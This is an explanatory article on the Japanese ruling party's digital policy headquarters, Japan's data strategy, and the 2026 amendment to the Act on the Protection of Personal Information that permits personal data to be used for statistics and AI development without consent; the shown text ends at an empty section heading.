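# Japan's LDP digital headquarters: data strategy and personal data rules for AI training

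## The party headquarters, Japan's data strategy and Data Free Flow with Trust

The Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society is the digital policy body of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party. It drafts proposals and has no legal powers. Since 2010, the headquarters and its predecessor committees in the party have published yearly proposals called Digital Nippon. Recent editions discuss at length how Japan could make more use of data and the privacy rules that limit such use. In July 2026, parliament amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which contains those rules, so that developers can use personal data for some kinds of AI without the consent of the people the data describe.

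### The headquarters inside the ruling party

The title page of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) places the headquarters under the party's Policy Research Council, which reviews government bills before the cabinet submits them to parliament. The similarly named Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society is a government body. It dates from 1 September 2021 and coordinates digital policy between ministries, according to the Digital Agency's *Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society*.

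The Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters traces its history to a special committee of 2001 in *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023). It was still a special committee in June 2020. Slides in Taro Yamada's *デジタル社会推進本部 提言* (2022) show that it had its present name by 25 May 2021, when its members took that year's proposals to Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga. Yamada, an LDP lawmaker, chaired a subcommittee that held twelve hearings for the 2021 proposals. Most of the guests came from technology companies, including Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Japan, NTT and LINE, but the list also includes a disaster research institute and a hospital. It includes no consumer or privacy organisation, though the hearings were about digital policy in general rather than privacy law.

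Takuya Hirai, the first minister in charge of the government's Digital Agency, signed the 2024 proposals as head of the headquarters. Masaaki Taira, another former digital minister, was acting head in April 2026, according to Washinmura's *When I Create a PT, It Almost Becomes National Policy* (2026). That page is a repost of a press release, and its headline is Taira's description of the party's project teams, or PTs.

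The proposals regularly reach ministers a few weeks before the cabinet adopts its digital plans. The 2023 edition is dated 16 May 2023, and the cabinet approved its Priority Plan, the government's programme of digital measures, on 9 June. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) records that the headquarters handed that year's edition to Taira, then the digital minister, on 20 May 2025. The cabinet adopted a Basic Policy on data use on 13 June. This timing gives the party a chance to influence the year's plans, but ministries are drafting over the same weeks, so the dates don't show which parts of a plan came from the party.

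The creation of the Digital Agency is the best-supported example of influence. The party committee proposed the agency in June 2020, Suga made it a central promise on taking office that September, parliament passed the necessary laws in May 2021, and the agency opened in September 2021. The headquarters' claim to the 2016 basic law on data use is weaker. In a summary of its 2023 proposals, the Liberal Democratic Party (2023) counted that law among the results of Digital Nippon. In the full text, however, the party credited a cross-party group of lawmakers, in which the LDP played the central part, with getting the law through parliament.

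The headquarters also presses the privacy regulator directly. In the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), it said it would keep questioning the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which writes policy under the APPI and enforces the act, about how the commission was taking the party's proposals into account.

### Data Free Flow with Trust

Japan's best-known idea on data is Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. It holds that data should cross borders freely where privacy, security and intellectual property are safe. At the time, the European Union already restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, while China and others required companies to keep some data within their borders, a practice known as data localisation. DFFT allows restrictions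 that protect people, so most of the practical work concerns how much protection is enough and how countries with different laws can accept each other's protections.

Japan held the G20 presidency that year, and the leaders backed the concept at their Osaka summit in June. Abe also launched the Osaka Track there, a process for negotiating rules on data flows and electronic commerce alongside talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). India, Indonesia and South Africa did not join. The Indian government argued that such rules should be negotiated in the WTO, where members decide by consensus, and that developing countries needed room to write their own data laws first.

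After Osaka, the G7, a smaller and more like-minded group, continued the work. According to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2023 proposals, the G7 produced a roadmap under the British presidency in 2021 and an action plan under the German presidency in 2022, then agreed under Japan's presidency in April 2023 to create an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP). The IAP is a standing framework for projects on cross-border data. Its early agenda, as the Liberal Democratic Party described it in 2024, included a repository of national data regulations and trials of privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods of computing statistics on data without revealing the data. Such projects can make it cheaper for a company to comply with several countries' laws, but they do not change those laws.

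Agreements outside the IAP have more direct effects. Japan and the EU recognise each other's data protection as adequate, which lets companies send personal data between them. As of May 2024, they had not settled whether this recognition would extend to academic research, which the APPI had only recently begun to cover. Japan has also promoted the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a company certification scheme that includes the United States, several Asia-Pacific countries and the United Kingdom.

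The headquarters adopted DFFT rather than originating it. Its 2023 proposals attribute the concept to Abe and leave it out of the opening list of the party's achievements. In 2024 the headquarters added a stronger industrial motive. It saw European companies and governments building "data spaces", shared systems through which firms in a supply chain exchange data, and feared that European rules would become the world's. It therefore wanted Japan to expand its own system, the Ouranos Ecosystem, while keeping it compatible with foreign ones. Ouranos was first used for batteries, because the EU's battery regulation requires supply-chain data from manufacturers who sell there.

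By June 2025 the IAP was housed within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Basic Policy on data use, the Cabinet Secretariat's *データ利活用制度の在り方に関する基本方針* (2025), commits the cabinet to working with the IAP on data security, partly in response to data localisation. In 2026 DFFT is less visible in the party's programme. The Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) lists AI, digital talent, disaster management, on-chain finance and a stronger Digital Agency among the proposal's subjects, but does not mention cross-border data. Because the notice is short, this omission is weak evidence that the party has dropped the subject.

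### From a basic law to a "process-oriented" strategy

The government was late to develop a data strategy at home. In December 2016, parliament passed the Basic Act on the Advancement of Public and Private Sector Data Utilization, which had been introduced by lawmakers rather than the cabinet. The act gave the state, local governments and businesses duties to promote the use of data. Like other Japanese basic laws, it set aims and responsibilities and left the detail to later measures, but little of that detail followed for several years.

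According to the Digital Agency's *Promotion of data strategy*, Japan's first data strategy was a task force's initial report in December 2020, and June 2021 brought the Comprehensive Data Strategy. It set principles for how public bodies should handle data and described an architecture with layers for infrastructure, the data themselves, platforms for linking them, the conditions for using them, and rules. The Priority Plan then turned these layers into tasks with deadlines. The tasks included linking records through My Number, the national identification number, and building "base registries", authoritative databases of basic facts such as company details, land and addresses. In December 2023 the government added an action plan on preparing public and private data for AI.

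The headquarters made this history the main subject of Digital Nippon 2024, which pointed to two failures. During the pandemic, national and local governments shared too little information and could not pay benefits quickly. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, officials struggled to learn where evacuees were. Staff improvised by handing out rail company IC cards in shelters and linking each card's number to a name and address, which helped.

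The headquarters offered three hypotheses for why a decade of plans had not prepared the country better. The first was that the strategy had become a collection of fixed tasks in separate fields, and its general principles had not reached the people carrying it out. The second was that technology moved faster than the plans, so officials wrote a new "strategy" each time a legal problem surfaced. The third was that nobody had made clear how data strategy related to the strategies for cybersecurity and for training digital specialists.

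According to the same proposals, most tasks in the Priority Plan were running on schedule. This fits the diagnosis fairly well, since a government can complete its planned tasks and still find in an emergency that the results do not work together, but it does not establish it. The headquarters says that damaged communications, cut roads and support staff unused to digital tools also hampered the response in Noto, and a better theory of strategy would not have prevented all of these problems.

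The remedy was a "process-oriented" data strategy with two connected cycles. In the institutional cycle, officials plan a particular use of data, build and operate the infrastructure for it, look for legal or administrative obstacles, and change the rules before planning again. As agencies linked more records in the My Number system, for example, staff discovered in 2023 that they had attached some to the wrong people. The headquarters wanted the strategy to include ways of correcting such problems from the start.

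The technological cycle begins with a new technology. Government and industry plan its development, spread it through society, use it to create new services, and deal with the legal problems that arise. This last step connects the technological cycle to the institutional one. For instance, hospitals and offices might start using generative AI while the institutional cycle was still following a plan drawn up before ChatGPT. Lessons from that use would then inform the revision of the rules without waiting for the old plan to end. The headquarters proposed judging a project by whether its planners had thought in terms of such processes, whether the project had them built in, and whether they were running quickly and without obstruction.

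The headquarters called this a kind of thought experiment. It did not say how fast a cycle should turn or what to do when speed conflicts with careful lawmaking. That omission matters for privacy, where the headquarters wanted the law to keep up with technology but also warned the PPC against frequent amendments because companies would put off investing in data.

In its Basic Policy of 13 June 2025, the cabinet was also impatient for progress, but it did not frame the problem in terms of cycles. The policy starts from Japan's shrinking workforce, and the cabinet saw data and AI as a partial substitute for the lost workers. It blamed Japan's slow progress on paper-based work, old computer systems, incompatible formats, and laws written without wide data sharing in mind, all of which reinforce one another. The government would build common formats and platforms, give data holders reasons to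 share, and set rules for handling data safely. Medicine, finance, education, mobility and industry would come first. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2025 概要* (2025), ministers also planned to overhaul the 2016 basic law and introduce an early bill to amend the APPI.

On 7 July 2026 Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced that the council that had adopted the Basic Policy alongside the cabinet would become an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, with its secretariat in the Digital Agency. The change is in line with the headquarters' 2024 request that the agency become the command centre for data policy. But Kihara, whose remarks appear in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *デジタル行財政改革会議* (2026), attributed the decision to an instruction from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in June. The new council first met on 22 October, according to the Prime Minister's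 Office of Japan's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), and is due to produce an interim report by the end of the year.

### The privacy law before the 2026 amendment

Parliament passed the APPI, a general law covering most sectors, in 2003. Before the 2026 amendment, a company had to state the purpose for which it would use personal information and keep to it, but it did not need consent to collect ordinary information or to use it for that purpose. A retailer could train a model on its own sales records if that use fell within the purpose it had stated. Stricter rules applied to sensitive information and to transfers between organisations.

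Article 20(2) required businesses to get a person's consent before acquiring their sensitive personal information. The Act calls this information "special care-required", and it includes medical history, criminal record, race and creed. Exceptions included cases where another law provided for the acquisition, where someone's life was at risk and consent was hard to get, and where the person or a public body had already published the information.

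Article 27(1) dealt with third-party provision, the handing of personal data to another organisation, and here too consent was the rule. The exceptions covered:

- transfers based on other laws;
- protection of a person's life, body or property, where consent was hard to obtain;
- a special need to improve public health or the upbringing of children, again where consent was hard to obtain;
- certain transfers for academic research or to help public authorities with their legal duties.

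Suppose a hospital wanted to give scans and diagnoses to a company developing a diagnostic model. Because the records were sensitive and the company was a third party, the hospital needed each patient's consent unless an exception applied, even from patients it had last treated years before. It could hire the company as a contractor without asking patients, but the company could then use the data only for the hospital's purposes, not for its own product.

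Removing the names did not solve the problem. Under what lawyers call the provider-based test, data counted as personal if the organisation supplying them could identify the person, even if the recipient could not. The hospital could still use its patient register to match a nameless scan to a patient, so it needed consent even if the company could not identify the patient.

The Act did provide for two kinds of processed information. Pseudonymised information identifies no one unless somebody matches it with other information. The business that produced it could analyse it more freely than ordinary personal data, but could not generally pass it to others, and several businesses could not pool theirs for a joint analysis. In 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party cited employment data as a case where such pooling would be useful. A business could give anonymised information to third parties without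 consent, but first had to process it so that nobody could restore the original. For data on a rare disease, that can mean removing details a researcher needs.

Parliament had already made a way around these limits for medicine. Under a 2017 law, state-certified operators collect records from hospitals by voluntary contract, process them and supply them to researchers. Since April 2024 the operators have also been allowed to supply pseudonymised records, which keep more detail. The Cabinet Secretariat put the number of people in the scheme at about five million in 2025, out of a population of more than 120 million.

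The PPC has supervised the APPI since 2016. A 2020 amendment provided for a review of the law every three years, and the 2026 changes resulted from one of these reviews. In January 2025 the commission grouped the open questions under three headings: how far individuals should be involved in the handling of their data, how to deal with the risks of new kinds of handling, and how to make businesses obey the rules.

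The cabinet took a position on the first and third in its Basic Policy that June. It reasoned that some processing, including some AI development, seeks only general results that no longer correspond to any particular person, and so may not directly affect anyone's rights. For those cases it planned to consider approaches other than consent. It tied the change to stronger enforcement after the fact. The options included administrative surcharges, which a regulator can order a company to pay without a criminal trial. A year earlier the headquarters had warned that introducing surcharges without further study could make businesses even more cautious about using data.

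## The headquarters' case for loosening consent rules

The headquarters made its fullest case in chapter 6 of the Liberal Democratic Party's Digital Nippon 2024, published on 21 May 2024. The PPC had been reviewing the APPI since November 2023, and the headquarters wanted to influence the result. It started from the claim that personal data benefit the people they describe. People generate data when they see a doctor, use a bank or go shopping, and companies and hospitals that analyse those data can offer them better care and services. On this view, a rule that blocks a harmless use of data also harms the individual.

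### Consent fatigue and the grounds for sharing data

The headquarters acknowledged that the APPI does not always require consent, but argued that in practice organisations rely on consent so heavily that people are asked for it in many settings and agree without understanding what will happen to their data. It called this "consent fatigue". The APPI was supposed to protect data and promote their use with people's understanding, and the headquarters considered habitual consent a serious departure from that aim.

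The headquarters cited no survey of how often people face such requests or how they respond. Changing the law may also solve only part of the problem, because companies may keep asking for consent that the law never required. The best counterargument is that the exceptions for sharing data with third parties are few and narrow, so a cautious company asks for consent whenever it is unsure. The headquarters wanted the PPC to study how organisations work in practice and then set out clearer grounds for sharing data without consent, such as a legal provision, a contract or a legitimate reason.

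It gave four examples, all framed as questions:

- Must ambulance crews at a disaster always get consent before they look at a person's medical information?
- Does a bank need consent to give the sender's details to the receiving bank when a customer sends money abroad?
- If someone wants government offices to share their records, must the office that holds the records ask again?
- Does anyone need consent to pass on information that is already public on the internet?

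Only the example of public information applies directly to AI training. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and a company that compiled personal information from websites and sold it to those developers could need consent for the transfer. The other examples concern using a person's data to help that person, whereas an AI developer usually wants data about many people, most of whom have not requested anything from it.

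The ambulance example also adds little to the case, since the APPI already has an exception for protecting life where consent is hard to obtain. At most, the example suggests that crews may be unsure when the exception applies. The bank example is a good argument for letting companies share the data they need to carry out a contract. But that change would rarely help a developer, who would have to rely on a "legitimate reason" instead. The headquarters did not define that term or say how to weigh a company's reason against a person's objection.

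### Data the recipient cannot trace

The headquarters' criticism of the provider-based test is more relevant to AI. It thought consent should not be required when the recipient cannot identify anyone, because such a transfer hardly disadvantages the people concerned. It also thought that a recipient that did identify someone should answer to that person.

This would move the legal test, and some of the responsibility, from the supplier of the data to the recipient. The argument is strong where the recipient cannot identify anyone, but whether it can depends on what other data it holds or might later acquire. The headquarters discussed only recipients that cannot identify people, and did not say who should verify this or how often.

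The headquarters wanted to let several businesses combine pseudonymised information for statistical analysis, or give it to a third party to analyse. Suppose three recruitment companies each hold part of the same workers' job histories. Only the combined records would show how pay changes when workers move between the companies' clients. To follow a worker across the three sets, the companies would need a common code or some other way of matching records, which could also make the worker easier to identify.

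The headquarters therefore proposed banning anyone from restoring the data to a form that identifies people. Businesses might also have to notify an accredited personal information protection organisation, a PPC-approved private body that oversees its member companies. This proposal is the closest in the chapter to the 2026 statistical exception, and it came with the clearest safeguards.

The headquarters also wanted to simplify the APPI's categories of information. Successive amendments had left companies with separate rules for personal information, personal data, retained personal data, personal-related information, and pseudonymised and anonymised information, while telecommunications law added another category. A company had to work out which categories applied to a dataset, sometimes several at once, before it knew how to handle the data. The headquarters also thought privacy-enhancing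 technologies could end the conflict between business and regulation.

### Generative AI and punishing misuse

The headquarters argued that generative AI models improve by learning from very large amounts of data, so trying to remove personal information before training is not necessarily appropriate. It said the law should target misuse, and policymakers should ask how to stop people from using generative AI to abuse personal information without holding back the technology.

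There are good practical reasons for this position. Nobody can check billions of pages by hand, and an automatic filter that removed every name would also remove information about politicians, authors and historical figures that a useful model needs. The same training data can also lead to harmless or harmful uses, which a regulator may be able to tell apart only later. The argument is strongest for harms that someone causes deliberately with a finished model, such as impersonation, and weaker for leaks from the training data, which can hurt people before anyone has used the model.

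In 2024, the headquarters noted that the APPI is a general law and suggested special laws for fields such as health, education and disaster response, where the public benefit is large and the circumstances differ. It thought genome data could greatly help patients through treatment and drug development, but would need different rules for collection, processing and management. It also pointed to the drawbacks of treating hospitals differently from research institutions, which benefit from the APPI's exception for academic research. The 2026 amendment instead put the new exception, which extends to medical histories, in the APPI itself.

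### The regulator, surcharges and lawsuits

A policy of allowing data to be used for training and punishing misuse depends on the regulator, and the headquarters had little confidence in the PPC. It called for a thorough review of whether the commission's work since 2016 had helped society benefit from data, including how the commission was organised and how it conducted its discussions. It argued that because businesses collect and protect most personal information, the system cannot work without their trust. It also wanted the PPC to consult industry before issuing guidelines and Q&As, because companies treat these as rules even when they are not formally binding.

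The headquarters' most concrete complaint was about a PPC rule on data breaches, which required a company hit by a cyberattack to report to the PPC and notify the people concerned even if it could not confirm that any data had leaked. The headquarters thought this burdened companies heavily without clearly helping anyone, and wanted duties that reflected the level of risk. It proposed encouraging companies to assess privacy risks before they use data and to appoint data protection officers, with some legal advantage for those that did.

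The headquarters was much more hesitant about penalties. When parliament amended the APPI in 2020, a non-binding supplementary resolution by a committee raised the idea of administrative surcharges. The headquarters replied that Japan had not debated them enough. It thought circumstances in the EU and other places with such penalties were very likely quite different from Japan's. It wanted the government to study those circumstances first, then consider whether surcharges would solve a problem in Japan.

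The headquarters took a similar position on collective lawsuits, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many people. It cited "strong" opposition from business. It also noted that earlier amendments had widened people's rights to demand that a company stop using or delete their data, and said the government should first find out how people were using those rights.

These reservations weaken the argument for punishing misuse. If companies can train on more data without asking, people depend more on enforcement, yet the headquarters wanted to delay two measures that would make violations expensive. It sharply distinguished malicious operators from the many companies that try to manage data properly, and feared that broad penalties would frighten the second group. That is a reason to aim penalties narrowly, but the headquarters did not propose how to do so.

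The headquarters also questioned whether one body should both make privacy policy and enforce it. It said that most countries separate policy on data use from enforcement of data protection, and described a European system in which both the EU and its member states have a role. It asked the government to consider a similar separation in Japan as part of strengthening its ability to make policy. The chapter did not name a body to take over the PPC's policy work, but the Digital Agency would have been an obvious candidate because the headquarters had chosen it as the command centre for data policy.

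The headquarters used Data Free Flow with Trust to argue that if Japan wants data to move freely between trusted countries, its rules should be compatible with theirs and not strikingly stricter. The same reasoning limits how far Japan can loosen its rules, because a much weaker law could put the EU's recognition of Japanese data protection at risk. The headquarters' call for comparable rules is also somewhat inconsistent with its view of surcharges, where it stressed how different Europe was from Japan.

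### How the position changed from 2023 to 2026

The headquarters began its campaign to make Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" society with its first AI White Paper, published in spring 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. The AI White Paper 2024, published alongside Digital Nippon 2024, developed this aim. According to the 2024 paper's summary, companies would manage most risks voluntarily under guidelines, and the state would add only minimal binding law. The summary has no proposal on consent, and the detailed argument about personal data appears in Digital Nippon.

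In another paper from the same day, the headquarters' web3 team, which works on blockchain and related technologies, wanted people to be able to collect information about themselves from companies and public bodies in a digital wallet, then choose which parts to disclose and to whom. The team expected a future APPI amendment to support this and wanted such systems to share as little data as possible. In May 2024 the headquarters was therefore proposing both to reduce the role of consent and to give people better tools for exercising it. The two ideas are compatible, since a wallet suits an application for a loan or a job, while statistics draw on thousands of records at once, but the headquarters did not explain how they fitted together.

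In 2025, when Taira was digital minister, much of the argument moved into government. That June, the Cabinet Secretariat repeated in a policy paper the complaint that Japan's privacy rules are in some respects less flexible than EU law and make it hard to link data. Taira attended the government's expert panel on data use. The Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第12回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025) lists the panel's members that month, including the law professor Naoto Ikegai and the lawyer Jun Okada, who both later joined the seven-person working group of the headquarters' AI subcommittee. Ideas could pass between party and government through these shared members, though the overlap doesn't show in which direction they went.

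The PPC set out its own plan for amending the law in January 2026, in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針*. The bill was before parliament by 19 May, when the subcommittee published the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). The subcommittee no longer argued against the consent rules, and instead asked the Cabinet Office and other ministries to make the fullest use of the amendment for private-sector data by writing the detailed rules early, publicising them, advising companies and giving examples of permitted uses. It also wanted ministries to check the laws and guidelines in each field for other obstacles.

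The request concerned "vertical AI", systems that combine data, a model and an application for one field, such as medicine or finance. The subcommittee thought Japan could still compete here because success depends heavily on specialised data and practical knowledge, as well as model size. It saw a similar opportunity in "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Developers of these systems need records of how machines and skilled workers move, but companies hold this data separately and in different formats. The subcommittee listed worries about the APPI, unfair competition law and trade secrets among the reasons companies hesitate to share it, so a looser privacy law would remove only one of several obstacles to sharing factory data.

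The subcommittee also counted Japan's regulatory environment as an advantage, describing it as relatively favourable to the use of data. In 2024 the headquarters had feared that Japan would end up with unusually strict privacy rules. Both can be true, because privacy law is not the only law that governs training data. Since 2019, for example, Japanese copyright law has broadly allowed developers to train models on copyrighted works. Still, the 2026 assessment makes it harder to argue that data regulation in general is the main reason Japan is behind.

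The subcommittee was bolder on enforcement than the headquarters had been two years earlier. It rejected waiting for serious harm before starting to write a law. It also asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for malicious companies that refuse requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which the government uses to investigate AI problems and advise companies. But these proposals concern AI law and do not change the headquarters' earlier caution about surcharges under the APPI.

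Digital Nippon 2026 followed a day later. Japan FinTech Observer's *The LDP's "Digital Japan 2026" Policy Proposal* (2026) describes a programme of "responsible agile governance", in which officials repeatedly test a technology, identify its risks and revise the rules. Laws protecting safety and fundamental rights would stay stable, while guidelines would change with the technology. The article mentions neither the APPI nor consent. The headquarters may have considered the argument for loosening consent rules largely won, but this can't be established from a summary.

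### Business federations and the "AI colony" warning

Businesses did much to shape the 2024 case. On 4 April that year, the headquarters heard from eight business groups about the review of the APPI. They included Keidanren, the main federation of large companies, the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the Japan Association of New Economy, whose members include many internet companies. Rakuten, Mercari and NEC had spoken about data a week earlier. The PPC appeared at four meetings that April, and at one it answered questions about how other countries organise policymaking.

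The list of hearings includes no consumer organisation, although the headquarters said it was drawing on a range of stakeholders. Companies can explain what compliance costs them and which rules confuse them, but their testimony provides little evidence of whether patients or customers would object to a particular use of their data. The government's 2025 panel was somewhat broader, with a consumer adviser alongside a managing director of Keidanren, a vice-president of Hitachi and a representative of the drug industry.

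Some in business also presented the issue as one of national independence. In *デジタル経済化の進展と政策要望* (2025), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, warned that Japan would become a "colony" of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing systems. It noted that Japan's digital trade deficit had more than tripled in ten years, and blamed taxes and regulations that had not adapted to the digital economy. Its proposed reforms covered tax, regulation, immigration, working practices and local government finance, so privacy law was at most a small part of its explanation.

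Hisashi Matsumoto became digital minister in October 2025. In an interview for Jiji Press' *New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use* (2025), he said he had often been frustrated with medical data during his career as a doctor. He said Japan could gain enormously by improving its ability to develop drugs. He wanted to make medical data easier to use while protecting personal information, and called for a national debate on how to do both.

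Matsumoto argued more urgently by June 2026, when the lower house had passed the APPI bill and the upper house had yet to consider it. At a press briefing on 5 June, he said that Japan had to press ahead with AI development or become an "AI colony", according to The Standard's *Japan could end up an AI colony if it falls behind*. He said the point of the bill was that Japan "can't afford to fall behind" when AI was moving so fast. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that he answered opposition parties' concerns about leaks by saying the bill would not cause them and widened access only for statistical uses connected with AI development.

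*AI White Paper 2.0* describes more specifically how dependence might develop. The subcommittee explained that each self-driving car on the road collects data that improve the model. If foreign systems arrive first, they will improve with every kilometre driven in Japan, while Japanese developers fall further behind and carmakers become tied to a foreign supplier. A similar cycle could occur in medicine if hospitals adopted foreign diagnostic systems that learned from use.

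The "AI colony" argument is weakest on how much of Japan's lag comes from consent rules. Digital Today put investment in AI research between 2019 and 2023 at about $329 billion in the United States, $133 billion in China and $10 billion in Japan. The subcommittee itself said Japan trails in investment, companies' adoption of AI and the supply of skilled people. Easier access to data could make Japanese investment more productive, especially in medicine, where records are valuable and hard to obtain, but it would not close such a large investment gap. Easier access also would not by itself favour Japanese companies, since foreign developers that met the same conditions could train on Japanese data too.

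## What the 2026 privacy law amendment permits and requires

The 2026 amendment waives the consent requirement for making statistics and for developing AI models that no longer correspond to particular people. Companies cannot use this exception yet. The cabinet has until July 2028 to bring it into force, and in October 2026 the PPC was still working out which kinds of AI development would qualify. The amendment also introduces surcharges and tightens the rules on face data and children.

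### From the PPC's review to Act No. 56

The PPC began its review in November 2023 and published an interim summary in June 2024. The summary drew 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals, according to the PPC's January 2025 paper. Takao Takenouchi, who handles public affairs at the privacy technology company Acompany, traces the plan for supplying data for statistical purposes to a PPC paper of 5 March 2025. The cabinet backed a rethink of the consent rules in June 2025. The PPC published its policy for the amendment on 9 January 2026, and the cabinet submitted the bill to parliament on 7 April.

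Debate centred on medical histories. On 12 May the government confirmed to a lower house committee that the exception could cover unpublished medical histories with names attached. The committee approved the bill on 21 May, and the full house passed it on 26 May. In the upper house committee on 8 July, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze, a small parliamentary group, proposed excluding sensitive personal information from the exception. The committee rejected this and approved the bill. The full upper house passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it as Act No. 56 on 17 July.

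These dates come from Masayuki Watanabe's *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026), a law firm newsletter that reports majorities in both houses but no party-by-party vote. The failed proposal shows which three groups objected to the exception as drafted, but not how they voted on the whole bill.

The Act takes effect in stages:

- On 17 July 2026, a few preparatory provisions came into force.
- On 17 January 2027, some of the new penalties follow. They include a fine of up to ¥100,000 for lying to a supplier under the opt-out system, which lets companies supply personal data unless the person objects.
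- By 16 July 2028, on a date the cabinet will choose, the main part takes effect, including the statistical exception, the face-data rules and the surcharges.

### What counts as making statistics

The new Article 2(13) defines the activity that the exception covers. A business must extract and analyse elements of a large amount of information to produce information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about an individual, and the PPC's rules must recognise the activity as posing little risk to people's rights.

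The government told parliament that this includes AI development, but not every stage. Watanabe thinks pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large dataset, can qualify. Scoring individual job applicants generally does not qualify. Fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences, or feeding it someone's records to get an answer about them, may also fall outside. His test is whether the output comes back to an individual.

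The PPC secretariat's *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026) attaches organisational conditions to the definition. The developer must remove the correspondence between the model and specific people. It must also have systems to prevent other uses and unlawful transfers, keep the data secure, stop anyone restoring the source data, and delete data it no longer needs.

The government said it would treat wrongful restoration as improper acquisition of personal information. However, a developer that took the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach if its model still revealed someone's identity, for instance through a rare combination of traits. In practice, the law requires adequate precautions more than a guaranteed result, and it does not require the PPC or an outside auditor to check a model before release.

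### Two routes to the data

One route allows businesses to collect sensitive information that is already public, for example by web scraping (the automated copying of web pages). Under Article 30-2(1), the business may handle the information only for statistical work or to supply it to someone else for statistical work. It must first publish its name and a description of the work.

The information has to be public when the business collects it. A diagnosis published in a newspaper interview would qualify, but the same diagnosis taken from a private database would not. Scrapers benefit most when the information was posted by someone other than the person it describes or a public body, because the old law generally required consent in those cases. An example is a blogger writing about a relative's illness.

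The business must keep its notice up for as long as it handles the information, and must publish any substantial change in advance. It cannot use the information for anything the notice does not cover. A company that scraped posts to train a language model could not later use them to target advertising or vet job applicants.

The other route, third-party provision under Article 30-2(5), reaches much further because the information need not be public. As the PPC's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026) explains, a company can supply data for statistical work even if it originally collected them for something else. The recipient can also acquire sensitive information this way without consent. In return:

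- the recipient must handle the data only for statistics or qualifying AI development;
- the supplier and the recipient must both publish their names and a description of the work;
- they must agree in writing that the transfer relies on this provision;
- the recipient must secure the data, keep its notice current, and not use the exception to pass the data on again.

A company that scraped public information under the first route may supply it to one developer under the second, but that developer cannot pass it on to another. Foreign companies can also receive data if they maintain protections that meet PPC standards. The supplier must make sure those protections continue and publish information about them. Public bodies can also supply and receive data for these purposes. The government confirmed that a local authority could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names, for statistical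 work.

### A hospital group and a diagnostic model

Suppose a company is building a model to detect lung cancer, and a group of hospitals wants to supply the company with 300,000 chest scans and the radiologists' reports without asking each patient.

The group and the company must first establish that the project qualifies. Training probably qualifies, because the company wants patterns that hold across many patients. Using the finished model on a new patient produces information about an individual, so the hospital would need to handle that patient's data under the ordinary rules. Watanabe advises carefully examining any AI that estimates a person's health risk and shows it to them. The PPC will need to specify in its rules where development ends and use begins.

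The hospitals then work out what the model needs. It probably needs the scans, diagnoses, ages and sexes, but not street addresses, which do not help it find tumours. The hospitals can easily delete names and addresses from database columns. Radiologists' reports are harder to clean because a doctor may have typed a name mid-sentence. The government decided against requiring suppliers to clean all data in advance because much of it is unstructured and the work would burden hospitals.

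The supplier and the recipient both publish notices describing the project and sign an agreement that cites Article 30-2(5). The secretariat also considers it desirable for the supplier to check and record what the recipient will make, which data items it needs and how it will protect them.

The company can now train its model, but it cannot sell the records or use them to advertise to patients. If it also wants to build a model for heart disease, both sides must normally publish the change first. The company must delete the scans when it no longer needs them. It can keep the finished model as its own product if the model no longer corresponds to particular patients.

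Doctors still have a duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told parliament that following the exception's conditions would count in favour of a disclosure, but would not by itself make it lawful. Each hospital would have to judge whether the disclosure was justified.

The group has two alternatives. It can hire the company as a contractor without publishing anything, but the company still could not use the scans for its own product, a ban that the new Article 30-3 places directly on contractors. The group and the company could instead run a joint academic study. The amendment makes clear that the research exception covers ordinary hospitals and clinics, which previously fell outside it, unlike university hospitals. A joint study would not help if the real aim was product development.

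### Names and the right to stop

Press reports conflict on whether developers can receive names. The exception does not ban names, and the government confirmed that suppliers have no general duty to process data before handing them over. But a supplier may provide only what the recipient needs. According to the secretariat, it must withhold data that meet all three of these conditions: they pose a high risk to people, are unnecessary for the statistical work, and are not technically difficult to delete. A name in a patient database will usually meet all three, so the hospital must remove it, but a name in thousands of pages of notes may lawfully reach the developer because it is harder to delete.

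The government also said it intended to use the rules and guidelines to encourage deletion, pseudonymisation or other privacy-enhancing processing before data is supplied or used for training. Future guidelines could therefore make transfers of names rarer than the Act requires.

Reports also differ on whether people can stop the use of their data. According to the secretariat, people can still use Article 35 to ask the developer to stop using or erase their data, and to ask the supplier to stop providing it. But they generally need a ground, such as unlawful handling, a serious leak, the company no longer needing the data, or likely harm to their rights or legitimate interests.

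The amendment relaxes these conditions only for face data and for children under 16. An adult patient whose only reason is a dislike of AI training therefore has no clear right to withdraw a scan. The parent of a ten-year-old patient has a stronger right, unless stopping would seriously disrupt the hospital's work or another exception applies. These requests cover the records a company holds, but apparently not a finished model that meets the exception's definition, because such a model is not information about an individual.

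### Face data, children and surcharges

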